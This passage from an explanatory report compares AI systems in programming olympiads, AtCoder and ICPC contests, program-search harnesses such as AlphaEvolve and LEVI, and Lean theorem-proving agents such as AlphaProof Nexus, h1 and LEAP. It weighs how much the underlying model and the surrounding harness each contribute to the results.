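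OpenAI tested o3 on the same problems after the contest, using a version whose training data ended before the olympiad. It passed the gold threshold within the 50-submission limit, without splitting problems into subtasks or clustering solutions. It had learned to do some checking itself, for instance by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with those of a faster one.

o3 still had many attempts at each problem. For each olympiad problem, OpenAI generated 1,024 programs and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate. For the Codeforces rating, a learned scoring function chose ten programs from 1,162.

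The paper lists how many of the 1,162 programs were correct for each of 102 Codeforces problems, so we can estimate how much the ranking helped. The success rates add up to about 46, which is the number of problems that one random attempt at each would solve on average. Ten random attempts at each would solve about 62, or 61%. This percentage is called pass@10, or pass@*k* for *k* independent attempts. o3 solved 73 problems with the ten programs that the scoring function ranked highest for each. On one problem, only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct, and the scoring function still ranked one of them first.

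o3 therefore achieved its 2724 rating with the help of sampling and selection. OpenAI's claim that o3 doesn't depend on human-designed strategies for coding is still fair, because the ranking was learned and the olympiad rule was very simple. The rating would have placed o3 among the top 200 active contestants worldwide, but the very best people still solved more problems.

### Contests in 2025

An OpenAI system ranked sixth when placed among the 330 human contestants at the 2025 IOI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). That put it at the 98th percentile, up from the 49th for o1-ioi a year earlier. The ranking comes from OpenAI researcher Sheryl Hsu, and the company said it had not trained the system specifically for the contest.

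Other teams reached gold-medal level on the same problems in different ways, using models that anyone can download. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. Their harness generates many programs, clusters them by behaviour, ranks them and submits from different clusters in turn, much like the strategy OpenAI designed for o1-ioi.

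*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports gold-medal results for a model with only 30 billion parameters at the 2025 IOI, the 2025 IMO and the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). The model also did well on instruction-following tests. It covered a much broader range of tasks than any AlphaCode system, closer to what one would expect from a generalist model.

In the ICPC, university teams of three have five hours to solve as many programming problems as they can. An OpenAI ensemble of general reasoning models solved all twelve problems at the 2025 World Finals, which would have put it in first place. GPT-5 solved eleven of them, and a separate experimental model solved the last and hardest one, which no human team solved, after nine submissions.

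Google also reached gold-medal level at the ICPC World Finals with an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a general reasoning model. In a post on Google's own blog, *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, Breuer (2025) reports that the model solved Problem C, an optimization task that no university team solved.

AtCoder, a Japanese contest organizer, holds annual World Tour Finals with a separate division for heuristic problems. These are open-ended optimization tasks in which programs receive a score rather than a verdict of right or wrong, and contestants keep improving their programs until time runs out. AlphaEvolve works on similar tasks, but at the finals human experts attempt the same problem at the same time.

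In 2025, an OpenAI model worked on the heuristic problem for ten hours without human help and under the same conditions as the finalists. It led for most of the contest and finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were not good enough that year for the algorithm division, where programs must compute exact answers.

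### Contests in 2026

OpenAI won both divisions in 2026. The organizers had chosen a heuristic problem that they thought would favour people, but Dębiak guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score. He stressed that this was hard to estimate.

The algorithm division gave contestants seven hours for five problems. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored 8,300 points, while the best of the 12 human finalists scored 4,300. Two of the problems were not solved by any human. The system needed about three hours for one problem and longer for another, after several failed attempts at both.

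Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system as one model with a small harness for using more computation during the contest. He said the model had no internet access and was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release publicly. The Decoder doesn't report how much computation the system used or how the harness chose submissions, so the result can't be credited to the model alone. OpenAI sponsored the event, but the contest was public, and the organizers recognized both wins at the award ceremony.

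A more specialized system scored higher than every human contestant at the 2026 IOI. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes how NVIDIA trained versions of its Nemotron models on 22,000 selected programming problems. It also introduces GenCorrect, a harness that generates varied programs, evaluates them and uses the feedback to improve them.

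Specialized training raised the smaller model's score on the 2025 olympiad's problems by 161 points, from 130 to 291. Adding the GenCorrect harness raised it by another 177 points to 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3, though the harness might have added a different amount to the untrained model. The larger model reached 502.

NVIDIA then built a version of the larger model's system for the 2026 contest and tested it during the contest. It scored 535.4 out of 600 under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. Ginsburg gives the gold threshold as 361.12 and the top human score as 498.27. The system's score comes from NVIDIA's own account. People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) confirms the human score, which Xu Qiwen of China achieved among nearly 400 contestants.

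The 2026 ICPC World Finals have not yet taken place. Zawya's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gives the dates as 15–20 November.

### Human percentiles by date

The table gives the contest date for contest results and the publication date for other results. "Alone" means that the developers reported no added step for choosing among samples, though OpenAI still allowed these models ten submissions per problem. The percentiles can't be compared directly because they refer to very different groups. For example, OpenAI placed second in the 2025 heuristic contest, ahead of 11 of the 12 human finalists, which put it at the 92nd percentile of a group already among the best in the world.

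| Date | System | Class | Compared with | Human percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | AlphaCode | Specialist with selection | Codeforces contest entrants | 46 |
| March 2022 | AlphaCode | Specialist with selection | Active Codeforces users | 72 |
| December 2023 | AlphaCode 2 | Specialist with selection | Codeforces contest entrants | 85 |
| 2024 | o1-ioi | Specialist with selection | IOI contestants | 49 |
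| February 2025 | GPT-4o | General model alone | Codeforces users | 11 |
| February 2025 | o1 | General model alone | Codeforces users | 89 |
| February 2025 | o1-ioi | Specialist with selection | Codeforces users | 98 |
| February 2025 | o3 | General model with selection | Codeforces users | 99.8 |
| 2025 | OpenAI system | Not trained for the contest; selection not reported | IOI contestants | 98 |
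| 2025 | OpenAI model | Reasoning model; selection not reported | AtCoder heuristic finalists | 92 |
| September 2025 | OpenAI ensemble | Several general models | ICPC World Finals teams | Above every team |
| 2026 | OpenAI system, algorithm division | General model with a small harness | AtCoder algorithm finalists | Above every finalist |
| August 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | Specialist with selection | IOI contestants | Above every contestant |

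## What the underlying model contributes to program search

Contest results rarely show how much the model and the harness each contributed, because developers usually improve both at once. Their contributions are easier to separate in program search, because several systems modelled on AlphaEvolve are open source and work with almost any language model that can write code. Researchers can therefore change either the model or the harness, keep the other fixed, and compare the results.

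Both experiments need repeated runs and an equal budget for every system. Setting the budget as a number of model outputs gives a large model an advantage, because it ignores the model's higher price. With equal spending, a small model can make many more attempts.

### Why a single best run misleads

FunSearch found the record collection in only 4 of 140 runs on the cap set problem. At that rate, a team that runs it 24 times has about a 50% chance of finding the record, while a team that runs it once has about a 3% chance. If each team publishes only its best result, the first team's system will often look better, although the two are identical. Results are more consistent on some problems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that every FunSearch run beat the standard methods on online bin packing, where a program must fit items into as few containers as possible as they arrive.

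When the score is noisy, the search can also favor candidates that were just lucky. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) had several systems design scaffolds, which were sequences of model calls for answering math competition questions. Each system chose the scaffold that scored highest on a set of about 100 questions, including repeats. On the following year's questions, the accuracy of the chosen scaffolds fell by more than 10%. The new questions were probably harder, but simply asking the model several times and taking the most common answer lost only about 5% and ended up more accurate than all of the scaffolds. When the team retested the same scaffolds on the original questions with more repeats, they scored lower than before, so the systems had partly selected for luck.

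### One harness, different models

Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared Codey, the model FunSearch normally uses, with StarCoder, an open-source coding model. They concluded that the choice of model did not affect the results much, as long as the model had been trained on enough code. They regard the model as a source of varied, working code with an occasional interesting idea.

A language model proposes program changes that tend to resemble useful code. Earlier evolutionary systems changed programs at random, and somebody had to decide for each problem which kinds of change to allow. The comparison between two code models shows only that both can do this job, not that the model contributes little. FunSearch also makes the job fairly small by asking for only one short function.

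Novikov and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more in AlphaEvolve than in FunSearch. Results got worse when they used only small models, removed the background material from the prompts, or let the system change only one function instead of whole files. The model may matter more in AlphaEvolve because a capable one has more background to read and more code to change.

In the experiment mentioned earlier for its test of tree search, Gupta and colleagues also ran four models on three mathematical problems. They used their greedy baseline harness, which always builds on the best program so far. The table shows the best score as a percentage, averaged over five runs.

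| Model | Parameters | Outputs per run | Circle packing | Avoiding small triangles | Autocorrelation inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 1,600 | 78.4 | 24.5 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 1,600 | 93.6 | 56.1 | 96.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 320 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 96.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 160 | 97.6 | 89.8 | 94.3 |

The effect of the model depends heavily on the problem. On the triangle problem, replacing the weakest model with GPT-OSS-20B raised the score by 67 points, even though GPT-OSS-20B had only a fifth as many attempts. On the inequality, all four models scored within about two points of one another.

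The table can't show whether the 120-billion-parameter model is worse than the 20-billion-parameter one, because the larger model had half as many attempts. The GPT-OSS models are also hard to compare with these Qwen models, because only the GPT-OSS models reason before they answer, which can make a single output take much more computation.

### One model, different harnesses

The most drastic change to the harness is to stop building on earlier programs. When Novikov and colleagues did this, giving the model the starting program every time, AlphaEvolve's results became significantly worse. Progress was also slower when the system stopped evolving the instructions in its prompts. Both parts evidently helped AlphaEvolve, but removing parts from a complicated system doesn't show how well a much simpler one would have done.

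Gideoni and colleagues tested two simple alternatives. One samples programs independently and keeps the best. The other generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran without errors and asks for another batch. This method uses the programs' scores only to choose the final answer.

They compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Each method had a $20 budget per problem for Gemini 2.5 models. The simple methods always used the Pro version, while ShinkaEvolve could also use cheaper versions.

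| Method | Better than ShinkaEvolve | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Batches that build on earlier programs | 4 | 2 | 3 |

As Gideoni and colleagues report, independent sampling matched or exceeded ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the batch method did so on six. But independent sampling lost more often than it won. The batch method did about as well as ShinkaEvolve, though a more precise comparison is difficult because the team could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

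The same pattern appeared in ten machine learning competitions, where each method had 24 hours. The batch method beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, in six of them, while independent sampling matched or beat it in two. On a set of ten optimization tasks, with each method limited to 50 programs per task, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Perhaps ShinkaEvolve needs more attempts than that before its added complexity helps. Overall, letting the model see earlier programs seems to help, but this study detected little added benefit from an elaborate method of choosing which ones to show it.

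This may not extend to every problem. For the kissing problem in 11 dimensions, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. The simple methods reached 438 with $20 of sampling, and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. This doesn't show that AlphaEvolve's search method was better, because it probably also had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts.

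Gupta and colleagues used far more runs, testing each of their 30 harnesses five times on every combination of model and problem. They compared each harness's best score with the best of five runs of the greedy harness. To measure how much the greedy harness's scores vary by chance, they ran it 100 times per problem with each Qwen model and 30 times with each GPT-OSS model.

The harness that did best overall was only slightly less greedy. It modified the best program so far 80% of the time and a randomly chosen earlier program the other 20%. In 91% of the simulated comparisons, it beat the greedy harness on at least seven of the 12 combinations. If it were no better than the greedy harness, there would be a 2.3% chance of such a strong result.

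Correcting for the number of harnesses, 30, raises the 2.3% to 67.8%, which is no evidence of an advantage. Even if none of the harnesses were better than the greedy one, we would expect one or two to pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. The complete OpenEvolve design won in only 3% of the comparisons.

Some harnesses may still be better than others, since with five runs each and such a strict correction, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage. Some changes also helped in particular cases. For instance, occasionally returning to a random earlier program improved both GPT-OSS models' results on the triangle problem but lowered the scores for some other combinations.

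*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) reports a similar test on a different kind of harness. Smith's system makes a language model follow the scientific method. The model states a hypothesis, predicts a result, writes code, tests it and explains any difference between the prediction and the result. The new program it wrote for finding short recurring patterns in DNA scored higher than STREME, a standard tool, and ran 11 times faster. Smith then removed or changed parts of the procedure and compared ten versions with repeated one-shot samples from the same model.

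Seven of the ten versions did no better than one-shot sampling. The full procedure did worse, although it used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version gave the model only the problem, the required input and output format, and its previous attempt. Smith concludes that such systems sample and recombine knowledge already in the model instead of reasoning their way to something new. One task is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The best version also used feedback from an earlier attempt, so the test is better evidence against the elaborate procedure than against iteration.

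### Harnesses that did make a difference

Other researchers have reported clear gains from improving the harness while keeping the model fixed. *SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer to OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve that makes the model describe its strategy in words before it writes each program. The harness groups programs by strategy and periodically prompts the model to identify which approaches have stopped improving. These changes raised scores by an average of 20.6% on four computer systems tasks, with three runs of each configuration. On one task, the best run's score tripled, so that task may account for much of the average gain.

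*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open-source system, which beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems under matched conditions. Its developers attribute this to how its components work together, since no single component explained the results.

*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) reports the largest gains. Its system first prompts a model for several programs that take very different approaches, and keeps even the weak ones. It uses them to set up a database that, like AlphaEvolve's, draws on MAP-Elites. About 90% of the later requests go to a small model, which makes minor edits. At intervals, the system gives a larger model the best programs from several different groups and requests a new program that belongs to none of those groups.

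Tanveer used the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to run LEVI, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA, which was originally designed to improve prompts. Each had 750 evaluations and three runs. On a task about ordering database transactions, LEVI finished with an average score of 67.6, compared with 59.9 for OpenEvolve and 54.4 for GEPA. On a task about scheduling work on cheap but unreliable cloud computers, LEVI came close to its best score after about 50 evaluations, while OpenEvolve needed more than 600 to get near that score.

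Most of LEVI's advantage seems to come from the varied starting programs. Without them, its score fell from 68.3 to 62.8 on the first task and from 50.2 to 42.3 on the second, where it barely improved on its starting program.

These results are compatible with those of Gupta and colleagues, who didn't test this way of starting a search and used mathematical problems instead of systems tasks. Tanveer also didn't compare against a simple greedy harness. Gupta and colleagues found that such a harness usually did better than OpenEvolve, so beating OpenEvolve is weaker evidence than it seems.

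### The part that people write

Both kinds of comparison leave out how people set up the problem, which can matter more than the model or the harness. One of AlphaEvolve's problems is to find the smallest possible value of a bound in an uncertainty inequality, which limits how sharply a function and its frequency spectrum can both be confined. AlphaEvolve lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods also found 0.3521.

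Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimize. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached the same bound, 0.3482. Rewriting the problem improved the bound about 20 times as much as the original search had.

Hints in the prompt can have a similar effect. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles suggests placing some circles at the corners and edges and names a software package for adjusting their sizes. ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three runs with a plain description of the problem. This is weak evidence at most, because a gap that large in favour of the hints would occur about one time in five even if they had no effect. Still, when two systems are compared using different prompts, the difference in their results may come from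 the prompts.

### How far search can replace a larger model

LEVI is also the strongest case for using better search in place of a larger model. Tanveer compared it with published results from five other systems on seven tasks, and it had the best score on six. Those systems used GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro and cost $15 to $30 per task. LEVI cost $4.50 per task on all but one, which was 3.3 to 6.7 times cheaper. The exception was transaction ordering, where LEVI cost $12.50 and the earlier systems cost $20.

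This comparison changes the model, the harness and the budget at once, so it shows that the combination is cheap but not why. Only one of the two models LEVI relied on most, the Qwen model, was small. The other, MiMo-V2-Flash, has 309 billion parameters, of which it uses 15 billion at a time. LEVI also spends less on the model partly by evaluating more programs, which wouldn't be worthwhile if each evaluation took hours.

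In a separate experiment, Tanveer tested the substitution directly by running LEVI with and without its larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, on a budget of 50 cents, with three runs of each version.

| Task | Small model only | With the larger model for about 10% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering database transactions | 67.4 | 64.7 |
| Scheduling on unreliable cloud computers | About 50–52 | About 50–52, reached sooner |
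| Balancing the load across graphics processors | 57.2 | 63.9 |

On the first task, good programs all used the same basic approach, so the small model could reach them through minor edits and the larger model was a waste of money. On the load-balancing task, all three runs with the small model stopped improving at the same score, with programs of the same structure. The larger model proposed approaches that the small one never found, and with its help LEVI passed that score after spending about 10 cents.

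Gupta and colleagues' results show the same limit. Since no harness was best everywhere, they simulated starting 12 and dropping those that fell behind, within the total budget of five full runs. This works because a run's halfway score predicts its final score well. Across all 12 combinations, their best schedule raised the average score from 84.4 to 85.8. On the triangle problem, it raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 24.5 to 35.1, still far below the 56.1 that the 4-billion-parameter model achieved with the simple greedy harness. The same schedule lowered the larger model's score to 52.4.

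Search can replace a larger model when the smaller one can already produce the right kind of program and only needs more attempts or better selection. If the smaller model never proposes that kind of program, search has none to select. The results of program search are therefore more informative about the underlying model than the complexity of systems like AlphaEvolve might suggest, at least once people have written a good evaluator and stated the problem well.

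There is much less evidence about the strongest current models. The largest model Gupta and colleagues tested has 120 billion parameters, and Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5, which is now well behind the frontier. A stronger model might need less search, or might make better use of the information an elaborate harness provides. Gupta and colleagues also tested only TTT-Discover's search, not its other main component, which trains the model on the problem during the search.

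## Specialized proof systems against simple loops around general models

Theorem proving allows the same kind of test with stronger models. Researchers have run one general model in both simple and elaborate harnesses and compared it with AlphaProof, whose network can only write Lean proofs.

### The four agents of AlphaProof Nexus

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's framework for working on open problems in Lean. It is built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model. The user supplies a file that states a theorem, with the placeholder `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean compiles a file with this placeholder but doesn't count the theorem as proved, so Gemini can write a proof with gaps, called a sketch, and fill them later.

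The basic agent is a short loop in which Gemini edits the file, Lean compiles it after every edit, and Gemini reads the error messages. If the proof still has gaps when a session ends, Gemini leaves notes in the file and a new session continues from there. Several copies of the loop can run in parallel without sharing anything.

Another version adds AlphaProof as a tool. Gemini sends it the gaps in a sketch, and AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each one with a short tree search, typically 400 simulations.

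A third version adds evolution in the style of AlphaEvolve, in which ten copies of the loop share a database of sketches. Evolution requires a way to compare sketches, but Lean only checks whether a proof is complete. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore ranks seven sketches at a time by how plausible, clear and original they are. The harness turns these rankings into Elo ratings and uses a rule much like AlphaGo Zero's PUCT to pick the next sketch to extend. The full agent has both AlphaProof and evolution.

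One of its runs, on problem 125 in a catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, shows how the parts work together. The problem involves two sets of whole numbers. One contains the numbers whose base-3 digits are only 0s and 1s (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on), and the other contains those whose base-4 digits are only 0s and 1s (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question is whether the sums of one number from each set make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to *N*, however large *N* gets.

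Gemini guessed that the answer was no and wrote a sketch with four gaps. AlphaProof filled three of them but failed on the last, which contained nearly all the difficulty. Gemini then split that gap into smaller lemmas, one of them about powers of 3 that come close to powers of 4, and AlphaProof proved everything that was left.

### Nine Erdős problems out of 353

The team ran the full agent on all 353 Erdős problems that volunteers had written in Lean by early February 2026, out of more than 1,200 in the catalogue. It solved nine of the formal statements, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Not all nine are separate problems, since two pairs are each parts of the same problem and two statements are variants of the original question.

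The team also had Gemini choose 500 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) and translate them into Lean. A Lean upgrade made eight of them unusable, and the agent proved 44 of the other 492. To catch bad translations, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gives the first few terms of its sequence.

When the agent failed, it often put the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when prompted not to.

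### What AlphaProof and evolution added

After these runs, the team compared all four agents on the nine solved Erdős problems. They made 100 independent attempts per problem with each of the two agents without evolution. They divided these attempts into ten groups of ten and counted a group as successful if any attempt in it found a proof. They ran each of the two agents with evolution ten times per problem, with ten copies of the loop in each run. The averages in the table are calculated from the paper's success rates for each problem.

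| Agent | Average success rate on the nine problems | Erdős 125 | Erdős 152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 88% | 10% | 80% |
| Basic with AlphaProof | 89% | 20% | 80% |
| Basic with evolution | 69% | 0% | 30% |
| Full | 80% | 50% | 10% |

The basic agent solved all nine problems at least once. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, but about half as cost-efficient on the rest. Its lead on problem 125 may partly be luck, because with ten trials each, two equally good agents would show a gap that large about one time in seven.

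The test included only the nine problems that the full agent had already solved, which biases the comparison in that agent's favour. It leaves out any problem that the basic agent would have solved and the full agent did not. Such problems could easily exist. The full agent solved problem 152 in the original run but in only one of ten later attempts, so it was probably lucky the first time, and it may well have been unlucky on other problems that the basic agent can solve. The basic agent's perfect record is therefore more impressive than it looks, though it needed up to 100 attempts per problem. It is unknown how many of the other 344 problems it would solve.

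The model made far more difference than the harness. When Tsoukalas and colleagues ran Gemini 3.0 Flash and the even smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in the basic loop, neither solved any of the nine problems in 100 attempts each. Giving Gemini 3.0 Flash access to AlphaProof didn't help.

AlphaProof alone also solved none, using about 64 TPU hours per problem. The team ran only its tree search, without the training on variants of each problem, so this was not its strongest setting. Still, an agent that cost a few hundred dollars per problem solved research questions that AlphaProof's search did not.

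When the team planned the project, simple loops did poorly on competition problems, so they chose the full agent for the main run. They credit the basic agent's success to better language models and Lean's error messages, and they expect the full agent's remaining advantage to shrink as models improve.

### A simple loop at matched models

In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested simple loops more widely. Their harness, developed at Meta and also called h1, lets a model edit a Lean file, see the compiler's response to every edit, search Mathlib and try out fragments of code. When the model submits a proof, a separate program checks it against the original statement. If the check fails, a language model condenses the attempt into notes on what worked and what didn't, and the loop continues until it finds a proof or reaches its spending limit. The harness doesn't require the model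 to make a plan or divide the proof into lemmas.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model Nexus uses, a single h1 attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time on five of the Erdős problems, at an average cost of $121. Full Nexus succeeded 76% of the time, at an average cost of $317. Both averages include only successful attempts, but including h1's failures raises its average only to $138.

h1 never solved the sixth problem, Erdős 125. Lean ran out of time on all sixteen attempts. Moalla and colleagues left this problem out of the average because cost per success is undefined when there are no successes. Including it would lower h1's success rate to about 69% and full Nexus's to about 72%. The simple loop is much cheaper on these problems, but its higher success rate depends on leaving out the one where Nexus has its biggest advantage.

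The table shows the other main comparisons in which h1 and a specialized workflow used the same or nearly the same model. PutnamBench has 672 problems from past Putnam competitions, and FormalQualBench has 23 theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam. Goedel-Architect plans a set of lemmas and assigns separate agents to prove them. OpenGauss instructs a coding agent to cycle through planning, proving and review, and MerLean repeatedly breaks a theorem into smaller parts. Costs are averages per problem for PutnamBench and per solved problem for FormalQualBench.

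| Benchmark | Model | h1 | Specialized workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 508 solved, $0.46 | Goedel-Architect: 508 solved, $0.44 |
| PutnamBench | DeepSeek V4 Flash, larger budget | 598 solved, $1.08 | Goedel-Architect: 597 solved, $1.47 |
| PutnamBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 642 solved, $6.32 | Goedel-Architect: 642 solved, $5.80 |
| FormalQualBench, four-hour limit | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 to 8 solved in four runs | OpenGauss: 8 solved |
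| FormalQualBench, no time limit | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 solved, $43.92 | MerLean: 10 solved, $118.35 |

The PutnamBench results are close to a tie. Goedel-Architect used a second DeepSeek model in the second and third rows, and in the second row it also had four attempts and informal proofs to start from. The h1 costs for DeepSeek are estimates, so the small differences in price mean little. h1 matched OpenGauss only in its best run. The comparisons do show that a loop with no prescribed strategy can roughly match systems whose designers put a lot of work into their strategy.

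With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems in one attempt each. It solved the other two after extra attempts on an updated version of the benchmark that corrected the formal statement of one of them.

### The comparison with AlphaProof's 50 solves

FC100-solved contains 100 research problems that mathematicians have solved in ordinary language and volunteers have stated in Lean. The benchmark's developers report that AlphaProof proved 50 of them. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model that anyone can download, also proved 50 in h1 with an estimated spending limit of under $0.30 per problem, and proved 64 with a limit of $4.89 per problem.

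Stronger models did better still. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 66 with a $25 limit and 73 with a $150 limit, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78. A Google DeepMind agent, which Moalla and colleagues suspect is related to Nexus, had solved 66 with a $100 limit.

The newer systems differ from AlphaProof in both model and harness, and the field has progressed rapidly since 2024, when AlphaProof's small proof network was built. The newer models' training data may also have included the published solutions, in which case they would only have had to translate a known proof into Lean, which is easier than finding one. So the result shows that a buyer no longer needs a specialized prover to reach AlphaProof's level on such problems, but it is weak evidence about which training method is better.

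### The interface to Lean

The largest differences in the h1 paper are between simple loops. With Gemini 3 Flash and a budget of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 PutnamBench problems, while AxProverBase, also a minimal loop, solved 18.

AxProverBase makes the model write the whole proof again after each round of feedback, whereas h1 lets it change a few lines and see the effect at once. In 42% of AxProverBase's failed compilations, Lean stopped because the model tried to import a library that didn't exist. This can't happen in h1, which loads all of Mathlib in advance.

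Moalla and colleagues also removed or changed parts of h1. Without its search tools, scratch area and live information about open goals, it solved 49 of the 100 problems, down from 69. Restoring any one of the search tools or the scratch area recovered most of the loss, so the model evidently needs some way to look things up, but not a particular one. h1 solved 50 problems when the loop cleared its context and condensed its notes after every turn, 72 when it did so every ten turns, and 60 when it did so every 200 turns. Frequent resets discard useful context, while very long contexts seem to make the model less effective.

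Even the prompt had a large effect. On six Erdős problems, one attempt with detailed instructions did better than six attempts with one-line prompts. The detailed instructions explain the tools and tell the model not to give up just because a problem is famous or unsolved.

Comparing an elaborate system with a weak simple loop can make the elaborate system look necessary. Goedel-Architect's developers compared it with a basic tool-using loop that solved 54.5% of a 200-problem sample with 32 attempts per problem. Using the same DeepSeek model, h1 solved 89% of the full benchmark with one attempt per problem.

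### A structured harness that did help

*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. Like h1, the system uses only general models, but its harness prescribes much more of the work. If Gemini 3.1 Pro can't prove a theorem directly, the harness makes it write a plan in ordinary language and turn the plan into a Lean sketch with separate lemmas. The harness stores the lemmas in a graph, so a lemma proved for one plan can be used in all the others. Gemini also reviews each plan and rejects it if the lemmas are no easier than the original theorem.

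LEAP solved all nine of the Erdős problems that Nexus had solved, including the one h1 failed to solve. Kung and colleagues also tested it on Lean-IMO-Bench, their set of 60 olympiad-style problems. The table shows their percentages converted into numbers of problems.

| System | Language model | Solved out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 |
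| Numina-Lean-Agent, a flexible coding agent | Claude Opus 4.5, with advice from Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 |
| Aristotle | Specialized prover | 29 |
| Hilbert | Gemini 3.1 Pro and the specialized Goedel-Prover-V2 | 13 |
| None, 128 separate attempts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 |
| None, 128 separate attempts | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 3 |

Sharing lemmas solved eight more problems with the same model. The reviewer may matter too. LEAP solved the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam within two attempts with the reviewer, and failed in all eight attempts without it. In one of those failures, Gemini proposed a lemma identical to the theorem it was trying to prove, then got stuck in a loop. Nexus's developers had tried to prevent this behavior with a prompt, but failed.

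These results show that structure can help a strong general model, but they don't show that it beats a good simple loop. Nobody has reported running h1 on Lean-IMO-Bench, and Kung and colleagues don't give LEAP's cost on the Erdős problems. Numina-Lean-Agent is the closest system in the table to a simple loop. It is built on the coding agent Claude Code, which Moalla and colleagues found makes poorer use of the same model than h1 does.

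### Where trained provers stand

Aristotle combines a general model for informal reasoning with components trained to prove theorems in Lean. In the tests by Kung and colleagues, it solved 9 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, while LEAP solved all 12. Seed-Prover 1.5 is another specialized system, trained to work as an agent that calls Lean and responds to the results. LEAP and h1 get this skill from a general model.

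The narrower provers seem to fall behind in responding to feedback. Goedel-Prover-V2, which has 32 billion parameters, solved 3 of the 30 easier problems in Lean-IMO-Bench with 128 separate attempts at each. It solved 2 with one attempt and up to 20 revisions based on Lean's error messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 6 to 11 under the same change. A model trained mainly to produce complete proofs apparently gains little from feedback on its errors.

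But this doesn't show that general training beats specialized training at equal size. Google doesn't disclose the size of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is probably far larger than AlphaProof's network or Goedel-Prover-V2. Gemini 3.0 Flash, also a general model, solved none of the nine Erdős problems. A trained prover can also be useful as a component. With AlphaProof as a tool, the basic Nexus agent found proofs more cheaply on two of the six problems whose costs the paper compares in detail, and did about equally well on the other four.

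### The bitter lesson

In a 2019 essay, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge. He called this "the bitter lesson" because researchers keep putting their expertise into systems that simpler methods later overtake. AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish fits this pattern, and Moalla and colleagues present h1 as another case.

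AlphaProof doesn't fit neatly on the losing side of Sutton's argument, because its network learned to choose tactics from millions of its own attempts, the sort of method he recommends. When a general model in a loop outperforms it, both systems rely on learning and computation, and they differ mainly in how broadly the model was trained. Goedel-Architect's division into lemmas and Nexus's evolutionary search are better tests of the argument because people designed those strategies by hand.

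The results on these mostly favour the simple loop. The exceptions are Erdős 125 and one theorem that MerLean proved. Sutton's claim is about what happens eventually, so a few exceptions don't refute it. Moalla and colleagues argue that newer models will remove these exceptions. With the h1 loop unchanged, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 13 FormalQualBench problems, up from 9 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol proved the theorem that only MerLean had proved before. However, they tested the newer models only in h1. MerLean would probably improve with them too, and its advantage might reappear on harder problems.

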